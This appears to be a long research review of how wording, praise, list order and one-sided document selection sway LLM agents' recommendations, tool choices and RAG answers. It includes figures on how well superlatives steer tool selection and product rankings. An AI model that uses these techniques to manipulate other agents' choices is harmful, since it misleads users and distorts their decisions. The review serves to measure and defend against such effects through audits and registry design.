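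The size of the drop isn't very surprising, because both versions now contain the same sentence. Comparing them is like running one prompt twice, and 6.7% is about as much variation as that would produce. The rewriting removes the frame but doesn't make the model any less susceptible to framing. Removing the frame may be enough for a deployer, but the software has to find every probability and calculate its complement correctly. It can easily convert "4% of deliveries arrived late" but not "Late deliveries are a recurring complaint", and an agent's documents will contain many sentences like the second. The standard form also puts the favourable outcome first, and a consistency test can't show whether that order biases the advice.

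The researchers also left the wording unchanged and added an instruction to identify both probabilities and base the recommendation on them, however the user had phrased the outcome. Category changes fell only to 22.8%.

The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, reports a similar effect in *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026). Its researchers sent 900 prompts to each of nine OpenAI models, covering ten investment scenarios such as credit defaults, stress tests and portfolio performance. Each scenario presented the same financial information positively or negatively. The wording had its strongest and most consistent effects on judgments of client retention and of drawdown, which is how far an investment has fallen from its peak. Both are easy to word either way. For example, a firm can report the same retention figure as 90% of clients kept or 10% lost.

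Neither defining framing bias in the prompt nor telling the model to avoid bias reduced it much. It fell most when a person rewrote the prompt to present both the positive and the negative side. A separate model that looked for slanted prompts and restructured them also helped in most cases, but it didn't do better than the human rewriting.

A definition probably helps so little because it leaves the one-sided wording in place. The model still has to recognise the slant, supply the missing half and correct its judgment by the right amount. Zhang and colleagues' instruction spelled out the first two steps, yet most of the effect remained. A balanced prompt makes these steps unnecessary, but it can also add considerations that the original left out, so the CFA Institute's result may reflect extra information as well as fairer wording.

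### Does more reasoning help?

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models choices between gambles with stated payoffs, such as a 70% chance of $100. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, made much the same choices whether the gambles were worded as gains or losses. Conversational models were highly sensitive to the wording, more so than the 360 people who faced the same gambles. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning caused this difference.

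Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the steady reasoning models, yet it changed its recommendation in almost a third of the FrameBench-HPS cases. The difference between the tasks probably explains this. When a gamble states every payoff and probability, a model can calculate which option pays more on average, and the reasoning models' choices closely matched that calculation. The person thinking about a friend's startup gives a probability but no payoff, so a model can't calculate an average. If this explanation is right, an agent should be steadier when comparing two prices than when deciding whether a supplier is "reliable enough".

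*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) varied how much reasoning models could do. Seven models answered 30 questions about management decisions, five of them on framing, and the reasoning models could use up to 8,192 tokens of thinking. More thinking didn't reliably reduce bias. On the framing questions, all seven models shifted in the opposite direction from the way people usually do, but five questions are too few to establish a general rule. The models also used only part of their allowance, so the experiment provides little evidence about what long deliberation would do. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whether its limit was 1,024 or 8,192.

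Newer models may be less susceptible, but the evidence conflicts. *Testing how AI makes investment-related decisions* (Schmitt, 2026) describes a study in which Stace Sirmans and two colleagues put 25 investment questions to 48 models. One question described a bond as having either a 90% chance of keeping its investment-grade rating or a 10% chance of losing it. The models were much more likely to recommend investments that were described positively, though newer versions were less affected. FrameBench-HPS covers too few models to show a trend, but GPT-5 changed its advice slightly more often than the older GPT-4.1-mini.

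### When wording hides a social bias

Wording can also distort the results when a deployer checks a model for prejudice. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) used questions from BBQ, a benchmark about social stereotypes. Each of these questions describes two people from different groups and asks which of them has some trait, without giving enough information to tell. The correct answer is "Unknown" whether or not the question is worded negatively, so a shift in the answers between the two wordings is an error, whatever the wording might suggest about the person asking.

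Lim and colleagues define *framing disparity* as a model's bias score on positively worded questions minus its score on negatively worded ones. Across eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the bias was on average twice as large under negative wording, and up to four times as large for some kinds of stereotype. In the most extreme case, on a scale from −100 to 100, the smallest Llama model's answers about disability scored 28 in the direction of the stereotype under negative wording and 13 against it under positive wording. Averaging the two scores gives about 7, which looks mild but doesn't reflect the model's answers under either wording.

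Testing only with negative questions wouldn't solve the problem. On a second benchmark, which uses prompts about stereotypes, all eight models gave harmful replies more often when the wording was positive.

Existing prompts for reducing bias often lowered average bias but left a gap between the wordings. Lim and colleagues' method, DeFrame, has the model consider the opposite wording, write guidelines for a fair answer and then revise its first answer. On BBQ this cut the framing disparity by 92% and bias by 93%, but it adds several steps to each question. Like the CFA Institute's balanced prompts, it works by giving the model the missing wording. The models tested were small, and a larger one might need less help or respond differently.

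### From the prompt to the document

All of these experiments put the wording in the prompt. An agent's prompt usually comes from the user or the deployer and carries more authority than a web page. A sentence in a report is also only one of many things in the context that can influence the agent. The figures above may therefore overstate the effect of the same wording in a document that an agent fetches.

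A slanted question still affects a model's answers when the model has documents to consult. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) showed eight models the same summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatment in positive or negative terms, for example either whether it works or whether it does not work. The two answers reached the same conclusion in 72.0% of pairs, compared with 76.2% when the researchers asked the positive question twice. This gap of about four points is much smaller than the one in FrameBench-HPS. The studies measured different things, but wording plausibly matters less when the model has evidence that largely settles the answer.

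Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) got a worse result in *Framing QA*, which tested nine open models with leading questions about fixed facts in law, finance and medicine. Models could have good average accuracy and still almost never answer every version of a question about the same case correctly. This standard is strict, because a single legal case could have more than 50 versions and one wrong answer counted as failure.

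Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested conditions closer to an agent's by letting models choose what to read. The models faced choices modelled on the disease problem and could read up to four of seven information cards before deciding. Without cards, loss wording lowered the share of safe choices by 27 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model. With four cards, the drop ranged from 4 to 66 points. GPT-4.1's drop shrank from 62 points to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's grew from 60 to 66.

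Some models seemed less affected by the wording when they read more, but the content of the cards may explain this. Most of the details counted against the gamble, so they could have pushed a model towards the safe option without making it any less sensitive to wording. The cards also described outcomes both as kept and as lost, which resembles the remedy of stating both halves. None of the six models was using a reasoning mode.

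In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) put the gain or loss wording in the material the models read. They showed models two product cards for headphones with the same price, rating and specifications. One card said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep the product, and the other said that 1 out of 10 returns it. They then raised the price of the positively worded product until the model chose it only half the time.

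GPT-4o reached that point at a premium of 22.3%, even though it chose the cheaper product in 98% of trials at a price difference of only 2% when the cards were identical and neither had an added sentence. The premium was 7.6% for Claude Sonnet, 1.6% for GPT-4o mini and zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Jev. For coffee machines, GPT-4o's premium was above 26%, the highest premium tested. Restating a percentage as a fraction had no effect on GPT-4o, so it wasn't responding to just any change of form.

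The figures are rough. Each category had only six pairs of products, and in a smaller set of runs, GPT-4o's premium for the headphones ranged from 14% to 19% depending on how the instruction was phrased. The models also saw just two cards and had to answer "Left" or "Right". An agent on a real shopping site might find the return rate worded another way in a review, or open so many pages that one sentence had little effect on its choice. None of these experiments observed an agent finding a reworded document and acting on it.

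A premium of 22.3% still looks too large to be justified by what a buyer could sensibly infer from the seller's choice of words. Product pages rarely mention returns, so a mention might be evidence of the pump's quality. But on the earlier figures for manufacturers' pages, a buyer should put the chance of a good pump at 33% after reading "failed" and 50.5% after reading "succeeded". If a good pump is worth €60 more than a poor one, that difference justifies paying about €10 extra, whereas a 22.3% premium on a €410 pump is €91.

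## Praise and editorial presentation in product and tool descriptions

Sellers and reviewers state checkable facts about products, such as return rates, but they also write a lot that contains none, such as "a superb pump from a wonderful team". Experiments in 2026 found that such language can change which product a model ranks first and which tool an agent uses, although earlier research had suggested otherwise.

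### Relevance and style in conflicting web pages

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied why a model favors one web page over another in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They collected contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to find pages arguing each way. A model then read two passages, one for "yes" and one for "no", and had to answer using only that text. They paired each passage with at least five opposing passages and showed each pair in both orders. A passage's *win rate* was the share of these pairings in which the model gave the answer the passage supported. The five models tested included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2.

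The researchers then had another model edit the passages. Some edits added features that make a text more credible to people, such as scientific references, extra detail or a more objective tone. Compared with a control edit that only added "Thanks for reading!", these edits mostly made no difference or lowered the win rate. Edits that tied the passage to the question worked much better, even if they only added an opening line saying that the text was about the question.

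When Wan and colleagues asked the models to rate how convincing each passage was, their ratings were only weakly related to which passages won. If that is still true of newer models, asking an agent which documents sway it won't give a deployer a reliable answer.

In *Bias Beware* (2025), Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues rewrote product descriptions to appeal to known human biases. Signs of popularity consistently raised a product's place in AI models' recommendations, while claims of scarcity or exclusivity lowered it.

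### Rankings drawn from comparison articles

An agent asked for the best magnesium supplement will often base its answer on comparison articles, whose writers use editorial techniques designed to influence human buyers. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* (Alhamoud) introduces FramingBench, a 2026 benchmark that tests whether those techniques also change a model's ranking. It covers 19 techniques from research on communication and advertising, ten kinds of consumer product and seven models. Each test changes how a document presents the products but keeps their specifications, so a model that ranked products on specifications alone would not change its order. All seven models, including GPT-5.4, were susceptible. The strongest technique put a chosen product first in 76% of cases.

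The size of that effect depends on how often the product would have ranked first anyway. If five products competed on equal terms, each would rank first 20% of the time, so 76% would be a gain of 56 percentage points. For a product that already ranked first half the time, the gain would be 26 points. The 76% figure is also for the best of 19 techniques, so a typical one had a smaller effect.

The evidence on scarcity doesn't fit well with Alhamoud's conclusion that "the human persuasion playbook transfers reliably to LLM rankers". One example is the result in *Bias Beware*. In another study, Buecheler and colleagues added "Only a few left in stock" to one of two matched pairs of headphones at the same price. GPT-4o chose that pair in 95% of trials and Claude Sonnet in only 19%. A seller who used a standard marketing technique could therefore gain sales through one model and lose them through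 another.

### Praise in a tool listing

Agents choose tools as well as products. They often find tools in *registries*, public directories where each provider names and describes its own tool. A provider gains traffic whenever an agent picks its tool, so the description is also an advertisement.

In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested how praise in tool descriptions affects which tool a model calls. In each trial, a model read a request and two listings, then had to call one of the two tools. Both listings gave the same plain description of what the tool does, such as retrieving a weather forecast. One listing could also include praise or a checkable specification. Neutral filler kept the lengths similar, and every trial was run with the listings in both orders. A script confirmed that the praise contained no numbers, units or words about capabilities.

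The main experiments were *preregistered*, meaning that Wang fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. They used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Nano made choices in 11 applications, and mini in three because of cost. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model picked a tool when the tool's listing included the added text.

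| Added text | Example | Nano | Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative | "A world-class weather forecast tool" | +31 | +39 |
| Social proof | "A popular weather forecast tool among agent developers" | +18 | +16 |
| Authority | "Vouched for by well-known software architects" | +7 | +24 |
| Promised outcome | "Leave your users delighted" | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds together | One phrase of each kind | +44 | +43 |
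| Checkable specification | "Forecast grid resolution 9 km" | +28 | +40 |

When all four kinds of praise were used together, nano picked the tool in 96% of trials, up from 53%, and mini picked it in 90%, up from 47%. The weakest effects, those of promised outcomes on both models and of authority on nano, could be due to chance.

A single superlative did about as well as a specification, but the specification may have been of little use. A 9 km forecast grid is finer than some and coarser than others, and the rival listing gave no figure to compare it with.

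Wang set three further applications aside until the analysis was final. On these applications, the combined praise still added 35 points for nano and 31 for mini. None of the four kinds had a significant effect on its own, so the preregistered hypotheses about praise formally failed there. But the test was weak and would probably have missed an effect smaller than 16 to 26 points.

Some of the phrases are also borderline cases of benign framing. "Vouched for by well-known software architects" is vague, but it is false if no architect ever did so. Wang treats the results as provisional until two independent raters have judged which phrases make checkable claims. Which phrases are kept could change the numbers, though the verdicts were the same in an analysis that kept all of them.

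Earlier, exploratory experiments covered more models. Wang paired a neutral description with a sales-heavy one for the same tool, and the five models chose the sales-heavy version in 68% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 95% (DeepSeek-V3) of trials. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table because the sales text was longer and included words such as "fastest", which describe what a tool can do, and because Wang had picked applications where earlier runs showed large effects. They are better evidence that all five models prefer the sales-heavy version than of how strongly they prefer it. When Wang tested each kind of praise separately, Claude didn't respond to any of them.

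### When the praised tool can't do the job

If two tools are identical, choosing the praised one doesn't harm the user and isn't clearly an error. Wang therefore also added praise to the descriptions of tools that were unsuitable for the request.

In one case the user asks the agent to send a newsletter to all 120 subscribers in one message. The first tool's listing opens with "Quite simply the finest email sending tool anywhere" and three more sentences of praise. It then explains how the tool sends an email and ends with the limit, a maximum of 3 recipients per message. The second listing has the same explanation, no praise and a maximum of 500 recipients, so only the second tool can do what the user asked. When neither listing had praise, nano always picked the second tool. When the first listing had praise, nano picked the wrong tool in 20% of 40 trials. When Wang ran the same listings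 again for a different comparison, it picked the wrong tool in 30%, so results for any one application are rough.

The other applications with numeric limits varied widely. The last two rows of the table come from the applications that Wang had set aside.

| Request | Limit of praised tool | Limit of other tool | Nano's wrong picks without praise | With praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle a 300 MB file | 5 MB | 2 GB | 50% | 80% |
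| Find 15 sources | 5 results | 20 results | 8% | 68% |
| Book a meeting for 40 | 5 attendees | 100 attendees | 5% | 35% |
| Email 120 subscribers | 3 recipients | 500 recipients | 0% | 20% |
| Run a 5-minute program | 10 seconds | 30 minutes | 8% | 50% |
| Analyse 250,000 rows | 1,000 rows | 10 million rows | 3% | 13% |

Across the first four applications, praise raised nano's rate of wrong picks from 16% to 51%. Mini's rate rose less, from 0% to 21% across the two applications it was tested on, and all of its errors were in web search.

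When a tool's limit was its coverage or language, neither model ever picked the wrong tool. For example, when asked for the weather in Nairobi, both rejected a forecast tool that covered only the United States, however much its description praised it. This may not hold for every model, since Claude picked a praised tool with the wrong coverage in 18% of trials in the exploratory experiments. The other three models tested there never did.

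Wang split the results by type of limit only after seeing the data. The preregistered hypothesis pooled all the limits. In the main set of applications, it held for mini but not for nano, even though nano's errors were larger. Praise also made the listings longer in this part of the experiment, so length could explain some of the effect.

Wang suggests that the hard cases involved converting between units, such as megabytes and gigabytes, or a small shortfall, such as 5 results when the user needs 15. This fits the file example, where nano chose at random even without praise. It doesn't explain the meeting example, which only requires comparing 40 with 5 and 100.

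The harm from a wrong pick would depend on whether it produces an error. An email tool limited to three recipients would probably reject the newsletter, and an agent working in a loop could read the error and try the other tool. Wang's trials ended with the first call, so they couldn't show such a recovery. Praise did the most damage in web search, where a tool that returns 5 results instead of 15 produces no error, and the agent would carry on with a third of the results the user wanted.

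### The order of the list

Wang also showed the models two listings with identical text. Both models chose the first roughly 86% of the time, about 72 percentage points more often than the second. In the exploratory trials, DeepSeek and the OpenAI models also favoured the first of two neutral listings, but Claude chose the second in 79% of trials.

Praise could outweigh position for nano. A praised tool in second place won 98% of its trials, while a plain tool in first place won 76%. For mini, praise and first place helped about equally. Position had no effect when a coverage limit decided the choice.

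An average can hide how the two influences combine. In the tests with numeric limits and praise on the weaker tool, nano chose the capable tool in 49% of trials overall. But the rate was 71 points higher when the capable tool was listed second, which works out to about 14% in first place and 85% in second. This reversed nano's usual preference for the first listing, and Wang does not explain why. A tester who tried only one order could therefore find the same registry fairly safe or nearly useless, depending on the order.

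An agent's settings may matter as well as its model. In 7,000 shopping sessions with five models, Wadi and Ma (2026) found that a product's position affected the final choice mainly when the models used less reasoning effort.

### Changing the listing

A registry could separate a tool's limits from its sales text. Wang presented the same tools as ordinary prose with praise, as labelled fields with the praise in its own field, and as labelled fields without praise. In the four main applications with numeric limits, nano picked the capable tool in 49% of trials with prose, 75% with fields and praise, and 88% with fields alone. Mini's figures were 89%, 87% and 100%. Both models' results matched the preregistered prediction that fields without praise would beat prose with praise.

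That comparison changes the format and removes the praise at the same time. Wang later separated the two effects by going back to the trials in which nano had read prose without praise, where it picked the capable tool 84% of the time. Removing the praise alone would therefore have improved nano's choices almost as much as the full redesign. The fields helped nano mostly by making praise less distracting, and they had no effect on mini unless the praise was also removed.

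Deleting praise is hard when a listing mixes it with facts, as in "trusted by 300 factories". A registry can avoid this problem by having providers enter the facts in separate fields, but a provider could enter a false limit, so the registry would have to check the entries. Wang didn't test such checks.

Labelling a listing as an advertisement worked less well. In exploratory trials covering three consumer applications, a "Sponsored" label lowered the win rate of the tool with the sales-heavy description by 26 to 34 percentage points with four of five models, but by only 3 points with DeepSeek. The labelled tool still won more than half the trials with every model except Claude, where its win rate fell from 63% to 34%. Claude may have overcorrected, since the two tools did the same job and the label gave no reason to think the sponsored one was worse.

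A warning in the system prompt that some tools came from commercial partners lowered Claude's share by 12 points but had no detectable effect on the other four models. The CFA Institute's researchers got a similar result when they told models to avoid framing bias.

Similarly, *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* found that standard defences against prompt injection and other attacks were largely ineffective against framing in comparison articles. This is unsurprising when the articles contain no instruction for the defences to detect. Cleaning up the documents worked better, as did having users state their ranking criteria.

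One of Wang's side results suggests why stating the criteria might help. Some praised tools required access to the user's location and contacts, although the user had mentioned in the request that the task needed no personal data. In those cases, praise increased how often the intrusive tool was picked by at most about 3 points. In the newsletter request, by contrast, the user gave the number of subscribers but didn't say that the recipient limit mattered. The tasks differ in other ways, so this is only a hint. If the purchasing manager asked only for the cheapest supplier that was punctual enough, the adjectives on Birch's page would be irrelevant to the choice.

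A provider has little reason to give up praise on its own. Wang models this with κ, the factor by which praise multiplies a tool's odds of selection. For nano, κ was about 23 for the combined praise. If two equally good tools compete for 1,000 calls, each gets 500 when both listings have praise or neither does. When only one has it, that tool gets about 958, so a provider that dropped its praise while its competitor kept it would lose about 460 calls. Both therefore keep praising, although both would be better off if neither had to pay for the copy. A registry could end this prisoner's dilemma by removing praise before agents read the listings. The exact numbers are uncertain, since κ for nano was about 5 when the praised tool came first and 130 when it came second.

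### Why the 2024 results were different

The most obvious difference is that Wan and colleagues' passages disagreed about a question of fact and offered different evidence, so the model could base its choice on much besides style. Wang's listings were often identical apart from the praise, and when nothing else separates two options, even a tiny preference can decide every trial.

Buecheler and colleagues measured price premiums that show how weak such a preference can be. At equal prices, GPT-4o almost always chose headphones whose description had one extra neutral sentence, but a premium of about 2% cancelled the advantage. The phrase "a popular choice" was worth 0.7%, and an empty claim was worth 1.1%. On a €410 pump, 1.1% is less than €5, far below the €35 difference between Alder and Birch. Praise with such a small effect would matter only if the agent already considered the two suppliers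 almost equal.

More specific claims were worth a lot more. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8% to GPT-4o, though only 1.6% to Claude Sonnet, and the claim to be a best-seller with over 100,000 customers was worth 21.4%. Unlike empty praise, these claims tell a buyer something if they are true.

The effect of praise can't be explained entirely by the options being nearly equal. Nano reliably told the two email tools apart when neither listing contained praise, but praise still led it to choose the wrong one in at least a fifth of trials. At least for a small model, praise can sometimes outweigh a difference that the model can detect.

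The experiments also changed different things under the name of style. Scientific references and an objective tone suggest that a writer is careful, but they don't indicate that the answer is "yes". A superlative describes the product itself, so a model asked to recommend a product or pick a tool could easily treat it as relevant. The 2024 finding that relevance matters most might therefore still hold. When Buecheler and colleagues attached the audio experts' recommendation to a coffee machine, the recommendation's value to GPT-4o fell to 1.9%, compared with 21.6% for one from the right kind of expert.

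Newer models may be more sensitive to praise than older ones, but none of these studies ran both on the same task. Wan and colleagues' models date from 2023 or earlier, and nobody knows whether the phrase "a world-class weather forecast tool" would have affected their choices. Running the 2024 passages through current models, and Wang's listings through the old ones, would show whether sensitivity has increased.

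## One-sided selection and political stance in retrieved documents

A retrieval system can favour one side through its choice of documents, without any praise. In the pump purchase, for example, eight of the ten genuine reviews favour Birch. In 2026 experiments, this kind of selection strongly changed the decisions of several small models but had much less effect on OpenAI's Codex agent.

### What a skewed sample is worth

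It can be reasonable for an agent to change its mind after reading eight favourable reviews. Suppose the purchasing agent knows that either 70% of buyers prefer Birch or 70% prefer Alder, and initially considers the two equally likely. If the ten reviews are a random sample, each review that favours Birch multiplies the odds that most buyers prefer it by 7/3, and each review that favours Alder divides them by 7/3. Eight reviews for Birch and two for Alder therefore multiply the odds by (7/3)^6, which makes them about 161 to 1, so the agent should be 99.4% sure that most buyers prefer Birch.

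Now suppose the site always shows eight reviews for Birch and two for Alder, whatever buyers think. The split is then not evidence about buyers in general, so the agent should stay at 50%. If it still ends up at 99.4%, it has mistaken a chosen sample for a representative one. The reviews may contain other useful evidence, such as a report of a seal that failed in cold weather.

People make this mistake even when they know how the sample was selected. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked participants to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed. It added numbers from the other side only if the guessed side had fewer than three left.

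Someone who guessed "above" might see 110, 130, 130 and 150. The two hidden numbers must then be below 100, and such numbers average 70, so the best estimate is 110. Many participants instead averaged the numbers they saw, which gives 130. A reminder about the hidden numbers cut this neglect by about half, which suggests that many people hadn't thought about them at all. An agent usually has a harder task, because it doesn't know the rule that selected its documents.

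### Fifty posts about remote work

Usman designed an experiment to separate the effect of selection from the effect of wording. A small Google model, Gemma 4-e4b, wrote 100 short posts about remote work, 20 at each of five positions from strongly pro-office to strongly pro-remote. Each position had the same mix of calm, measured, heated and inflammatory posts, so neither side was angrier than the other. One pro-office post called the collaboration in a shared office "truly irreplaceable", and a pro-remote post praised judging people by output as "the most mature approach to modern work".

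An agent read 50 of the posts, five at a time, and chose to like, share or skip each one. It then recommended one of three company policies: five days a week in the office, a hybrid with three office days, or remote-first. Depending on the condition, 40 of the posts were pro-office, 40 were pro-remote, or there were 20 of each. The other ten were neutral.

Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model, recommended remote-first in all 50 runs with the balanced posts and in all 50 with the pro-remote posts. With the pro-office posts, it switched to hybrid in 34 of 50 runs. Gemma 4-e4b recommended hybrid every time, whichever posts it read. It may have been resistant to the one-sided posts, or the three options may have been too coarse to show a small shift. The agent's instructions also included a dislike of extremism, which may have made the middle option more attractive.

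Usman then gave the agents the balanced set with either the pro-office or the pro-remote posts last. Gemma's choice never changed, and Llama's changed too little to rule out chance. Wang found a strong effect of position in tool-selection experiments, but the model in those experiments was choosing between the listed items themselves, while Usman's agents read a long list of arguments before choosing something not on the list.

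The posts are closer to opinions than to evidence. A reader learns little about productivity from forty people saying that offices are irreplaceable, though a company might reasonably care how many of its staff think so. The agent had no reason to believe that the people who wrote them were representative of any larger group, so Llama's shift is hard to justify as a response to the facts.

### Predicting the effect from five documents

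Usman measures susceptibility by scoring each decision 0 for the office option, 1 for the hybrid and 2 for the remote option, then comparing paired runs:

susceptibility = average of (score after pro-office documents − score after pro-remote documents)

Zero means the two sets of documents led to the same average decision. A negative number means decisions followed the documents, and −2 is the strongest possible effect. Llama's 34 changes in 50 pairs give −0.68. The measure doesn't depend on which policy is best, so a deployer can't use it to judge whether the model made a mistake.

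Running a model through dozens of documents for every decision is expensive, so Usman tested whether five would be enough to predict the result. In this *counterfactual evidence audit*, the model reads five pro-office posts in one run and five pro-remote posts of matching strength and tone in another. Usman then uses the difference between the two decisions to predict the effect of 45 other posts, 35 on one side and ten neutral.

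The audit covered six decisions, including where to hire and whether attendance should count in performance reviews. Usman fixed the method before trying it on three new families of open models, LFM2.5, Granite 4 and Apertus, with 20 pairs of runs for each model and decision. Across the 18 combinations, the rank correlation between the five-document and 45-document effects was .855, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The forecasts were off by .167 on average, compared with .436 for a forecast of no effect.

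The audit's results reflected differences between models, not just how easy each decision is to sway in general. When Usman forecast the result for each decision from its average in four other model families, the correlation was only .284.

The audit flags a combination if the five-document effect is at least 0.20 in either direction. The table compares these flags with the effects of the longer sets, using the same threshold.

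| | Effect of 0.20 or more with 45 documents | Smaller effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the audit | 9 | 0 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 5 |

All nine flags were correct, a precision of 1.00, and the audit caught nine of the 13 larger effects, a sensitivity of .69. Nine flags are too few to establish perfect precision, since an audit whose flags were right 80% of the time would still get nine out of nine about 13% of the time. One flag was correct only in a loose sense, because in LFM2.5's decision on office investment, the five posts moved the model away from the side they supported, while the 45 posts moved it towards that side.

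A flag is therefore a good reason to investigate, but passing the audit is only weak evidence that there is no effect. Three of the four missed effects came from Apertus, which the audit had correctly flagged on two other decisions. A deployer would need to audit each decision separately and run longer tests on some of the combinations that pass.

### A retrieved dossier and a warning

A social media feed is an unusual source for a business decision, so Usman also gave seven model families the same 45 posts as a single dossier of retrieved documents, with no liking or sharing. Five of the seven shifted more with the dossier than with the feed. Models that were more susceptible to the feed also tended to be more susceptible to the dossier, with a correlation of .750. The five-document audit, which used the feed format, predicted the dossier results less well. Its correlation of .631 could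 be due to chance with only seven models (p = .071), so a deployer who uses RAG should run the audit in the retrieved-document format.

Usman also tried a *provenance warning*, which told the model that an untrusted ranking system had chosen the documents and might have deliberately overrepresented one viewpoint. It told the model to treat the balance of opinion as unrepresentative and "assess each claim on its merits". Susceptibility fell by only .025 on average, from about .6, and the change could easily be due to chance. OLMo 3 improved noticeably, but three of the seven models became slightly more susceptible.

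People also struggle to correct for evidence they know is one-sided. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave students summaries of six legal cases and asked how many of 20 jurors would side with the plaintiff. Some students read only one side's arguments, though the researchers repeatedly told them that the jurors had read both. On average, students who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5, and those who read both predicted 11.3. Students who read only one side were also slightly more confident in their predictions than those who read both.

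The bias was much smaller when students had to judge the relative strength of the side they hadn't heard. Usman's warning didn't include such an instruction. An agent can assess every claim in a pro-office dossier on its merits and find most of them reasonable without considering the missing pro-remote posts. The warning also left out which side the ranker favoured and by how much, whereas Enke's participants had enough information to calculate the correction. An instruction to estimate the strength of the missing case might work better, but Usman didn't test one.

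### A weaker effect in Codex

Usman separately tested three tiers of OpenAI's Codex agent (GPT-5.6-Sol, GPT-5.6-Terra and GPT-5.6-Luna). Each run used a low reasoning setting, had no access to tools and returned all six decisions at once. The 45-document sets had no statistically significant effects after correction for testing 18 combinations.

Five posts still had a clear influence. Luna's susceptibility to them ranged from −0.65 to −0.75, depending on the decision, while with 45 posts it ranged from −0.05 to −0.40. Oddly, a larger number of one-sided posts had less effect. Perhaps a long run of similar posts makes the slant easier to notice, or the ten neutral posts reduced the effect, since the short sets had none. Usman can't separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it.

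Codex may still be affected. Sol and Luna both showed an effect of −0.40 on the same decision, how much attendance should count in performance reviews, and both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero before the correction. With 20 pairs of runs per tier, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The 18 combinations also ranked in nearly the same order with five documents as with 45 (correlation .951), which would be surprising if the 45-document results were only noise.

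The rest of Usman's evidence comes mainly from small open models, most with 4 to 20 billion parameters, and from a single synthetic debate. Nobody checked with human readers that the two sides' posts were equally persuasive. Real documents contain more facts and come from sources with reputations, which could make an agent more or less willing to follow the majority.

### When the agent chooses what to read

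Usman's agents read everything they received, but a research agent runs its own searches, opens some of the results and decides when to stop. An early article favouring Birch might lead it to search for more of Birch's strengths and stop before it finds the complaints. Its report could then be one-sided even if it cites every source correctly.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, measured one-sided selection by comparing the documents an agent opened with the *candidate pool*, all the documents available to it. They scored each document from −1 to 1 by which side it supported and how strongly. They then gave the public Open Deep Research agent 36 benchmark tasks, once with the supporting documents ranked first and once with the opposing documents first, keeping the pool the same.

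After the agent had opened two documents, the average score of what it had read differed by 0.58 between the two rankings. Two documents from a list sorted by side will almost always favor one side, so 0.58 is close to a worst case. By the fourth search, the agent's queries differed in 64% of the paired runs. In a larger test with medical studies and two open models, the gap in average score was 0.24 after four rounds. Both gaps describe the evidence the agents read, not the conclusions they drew.

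These results are compatible with Usman's finding that order made no difference. Usman's agents read all 50 posts in either order, so the order didn't affect which arguments they saw. When an agent opens only the top few results, the ranking determines what it reads.

Xiao and colleagues propose a statistical correction. It predicts which side each document in the pool supports, then adjusts that prediction using the documents the agent read and the recorded probability that it would open each one. In the Open Deep Research test, this cut the average error in estimating the balance of the pool from 0.57 to 0.23. But the prediction alone, which ignored what the agent had read, had an error of 0.24, so most of the improvement came from looking at the whole pool. A deployer could look at every document in an internal collection but not on the open web.

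### Political slant in generated answers

A system can also introduce a slant after retrieval, when it condenses several articles into one answer. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (Lai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) studies this in American political news with a benchmark called PoliFrameQA. The benchmark has 1,907 questions, each with three articles on the same event from left-leaning, centre and right-leaning outlets. The labels come from AllSides, which rates news outlets. "Centre" describes a relative position and doesn't mean that an article is neutral.

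One question is how Dan Bishop's association with President Trump influenced his victory in a North Carolina special election. The Fox News article describes a Trump rally and the high stakes of the vote, while the NBC News article describes a race in the shadow of an earlier ballot scandal. An answer drawn from all three articles emphasised that the rally had energised Republican voters. A reader wouldn't know which article the emphasis came from.

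To trace such choices, Lai and colleagues first had GPT-4o-mini answer each question from one article at a time. They split the answers into about 71,400 single factual statements and labelled them in two stages. First, they separated facts that appeared in more than one side's answer from those that appeared in only one. Then they compared each one-sided fact with how the other two answers covered the same question, to judge whether including it could sway a reader. They labelled about 5,200 facts "biased" in this way, though such facts can be entirely true.

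Annotators disagreed quite often about the second stage. Five annotators judged each of 594 facts, with moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). Other versions of the statistic gave about 0.29. Lai and colleagues labelled the remaining facts with a model that matched the annotators' majority about as well as a single annotator could.

The label also mixes selection with wording. All the annotators who voted on the statement "Rod Blagojevich undermined democracy" called it biased, but the statement is as much a loaded judgment as a selected fact. PoliFrameQA is therefore a less pure test of selection than Usman's.

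Lai and colleagues then gave each model all three articles and counted how many of each side's biased facts appeared in its answer. On the full benchmark, all four models they compared reproduced a larger share of the right-leaning articles' biased facts than of the centre articles', by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, but none of these gaps was statistically significant on its own. The share for left-leaning articles was higher than for centre articles in some models and lower in others.

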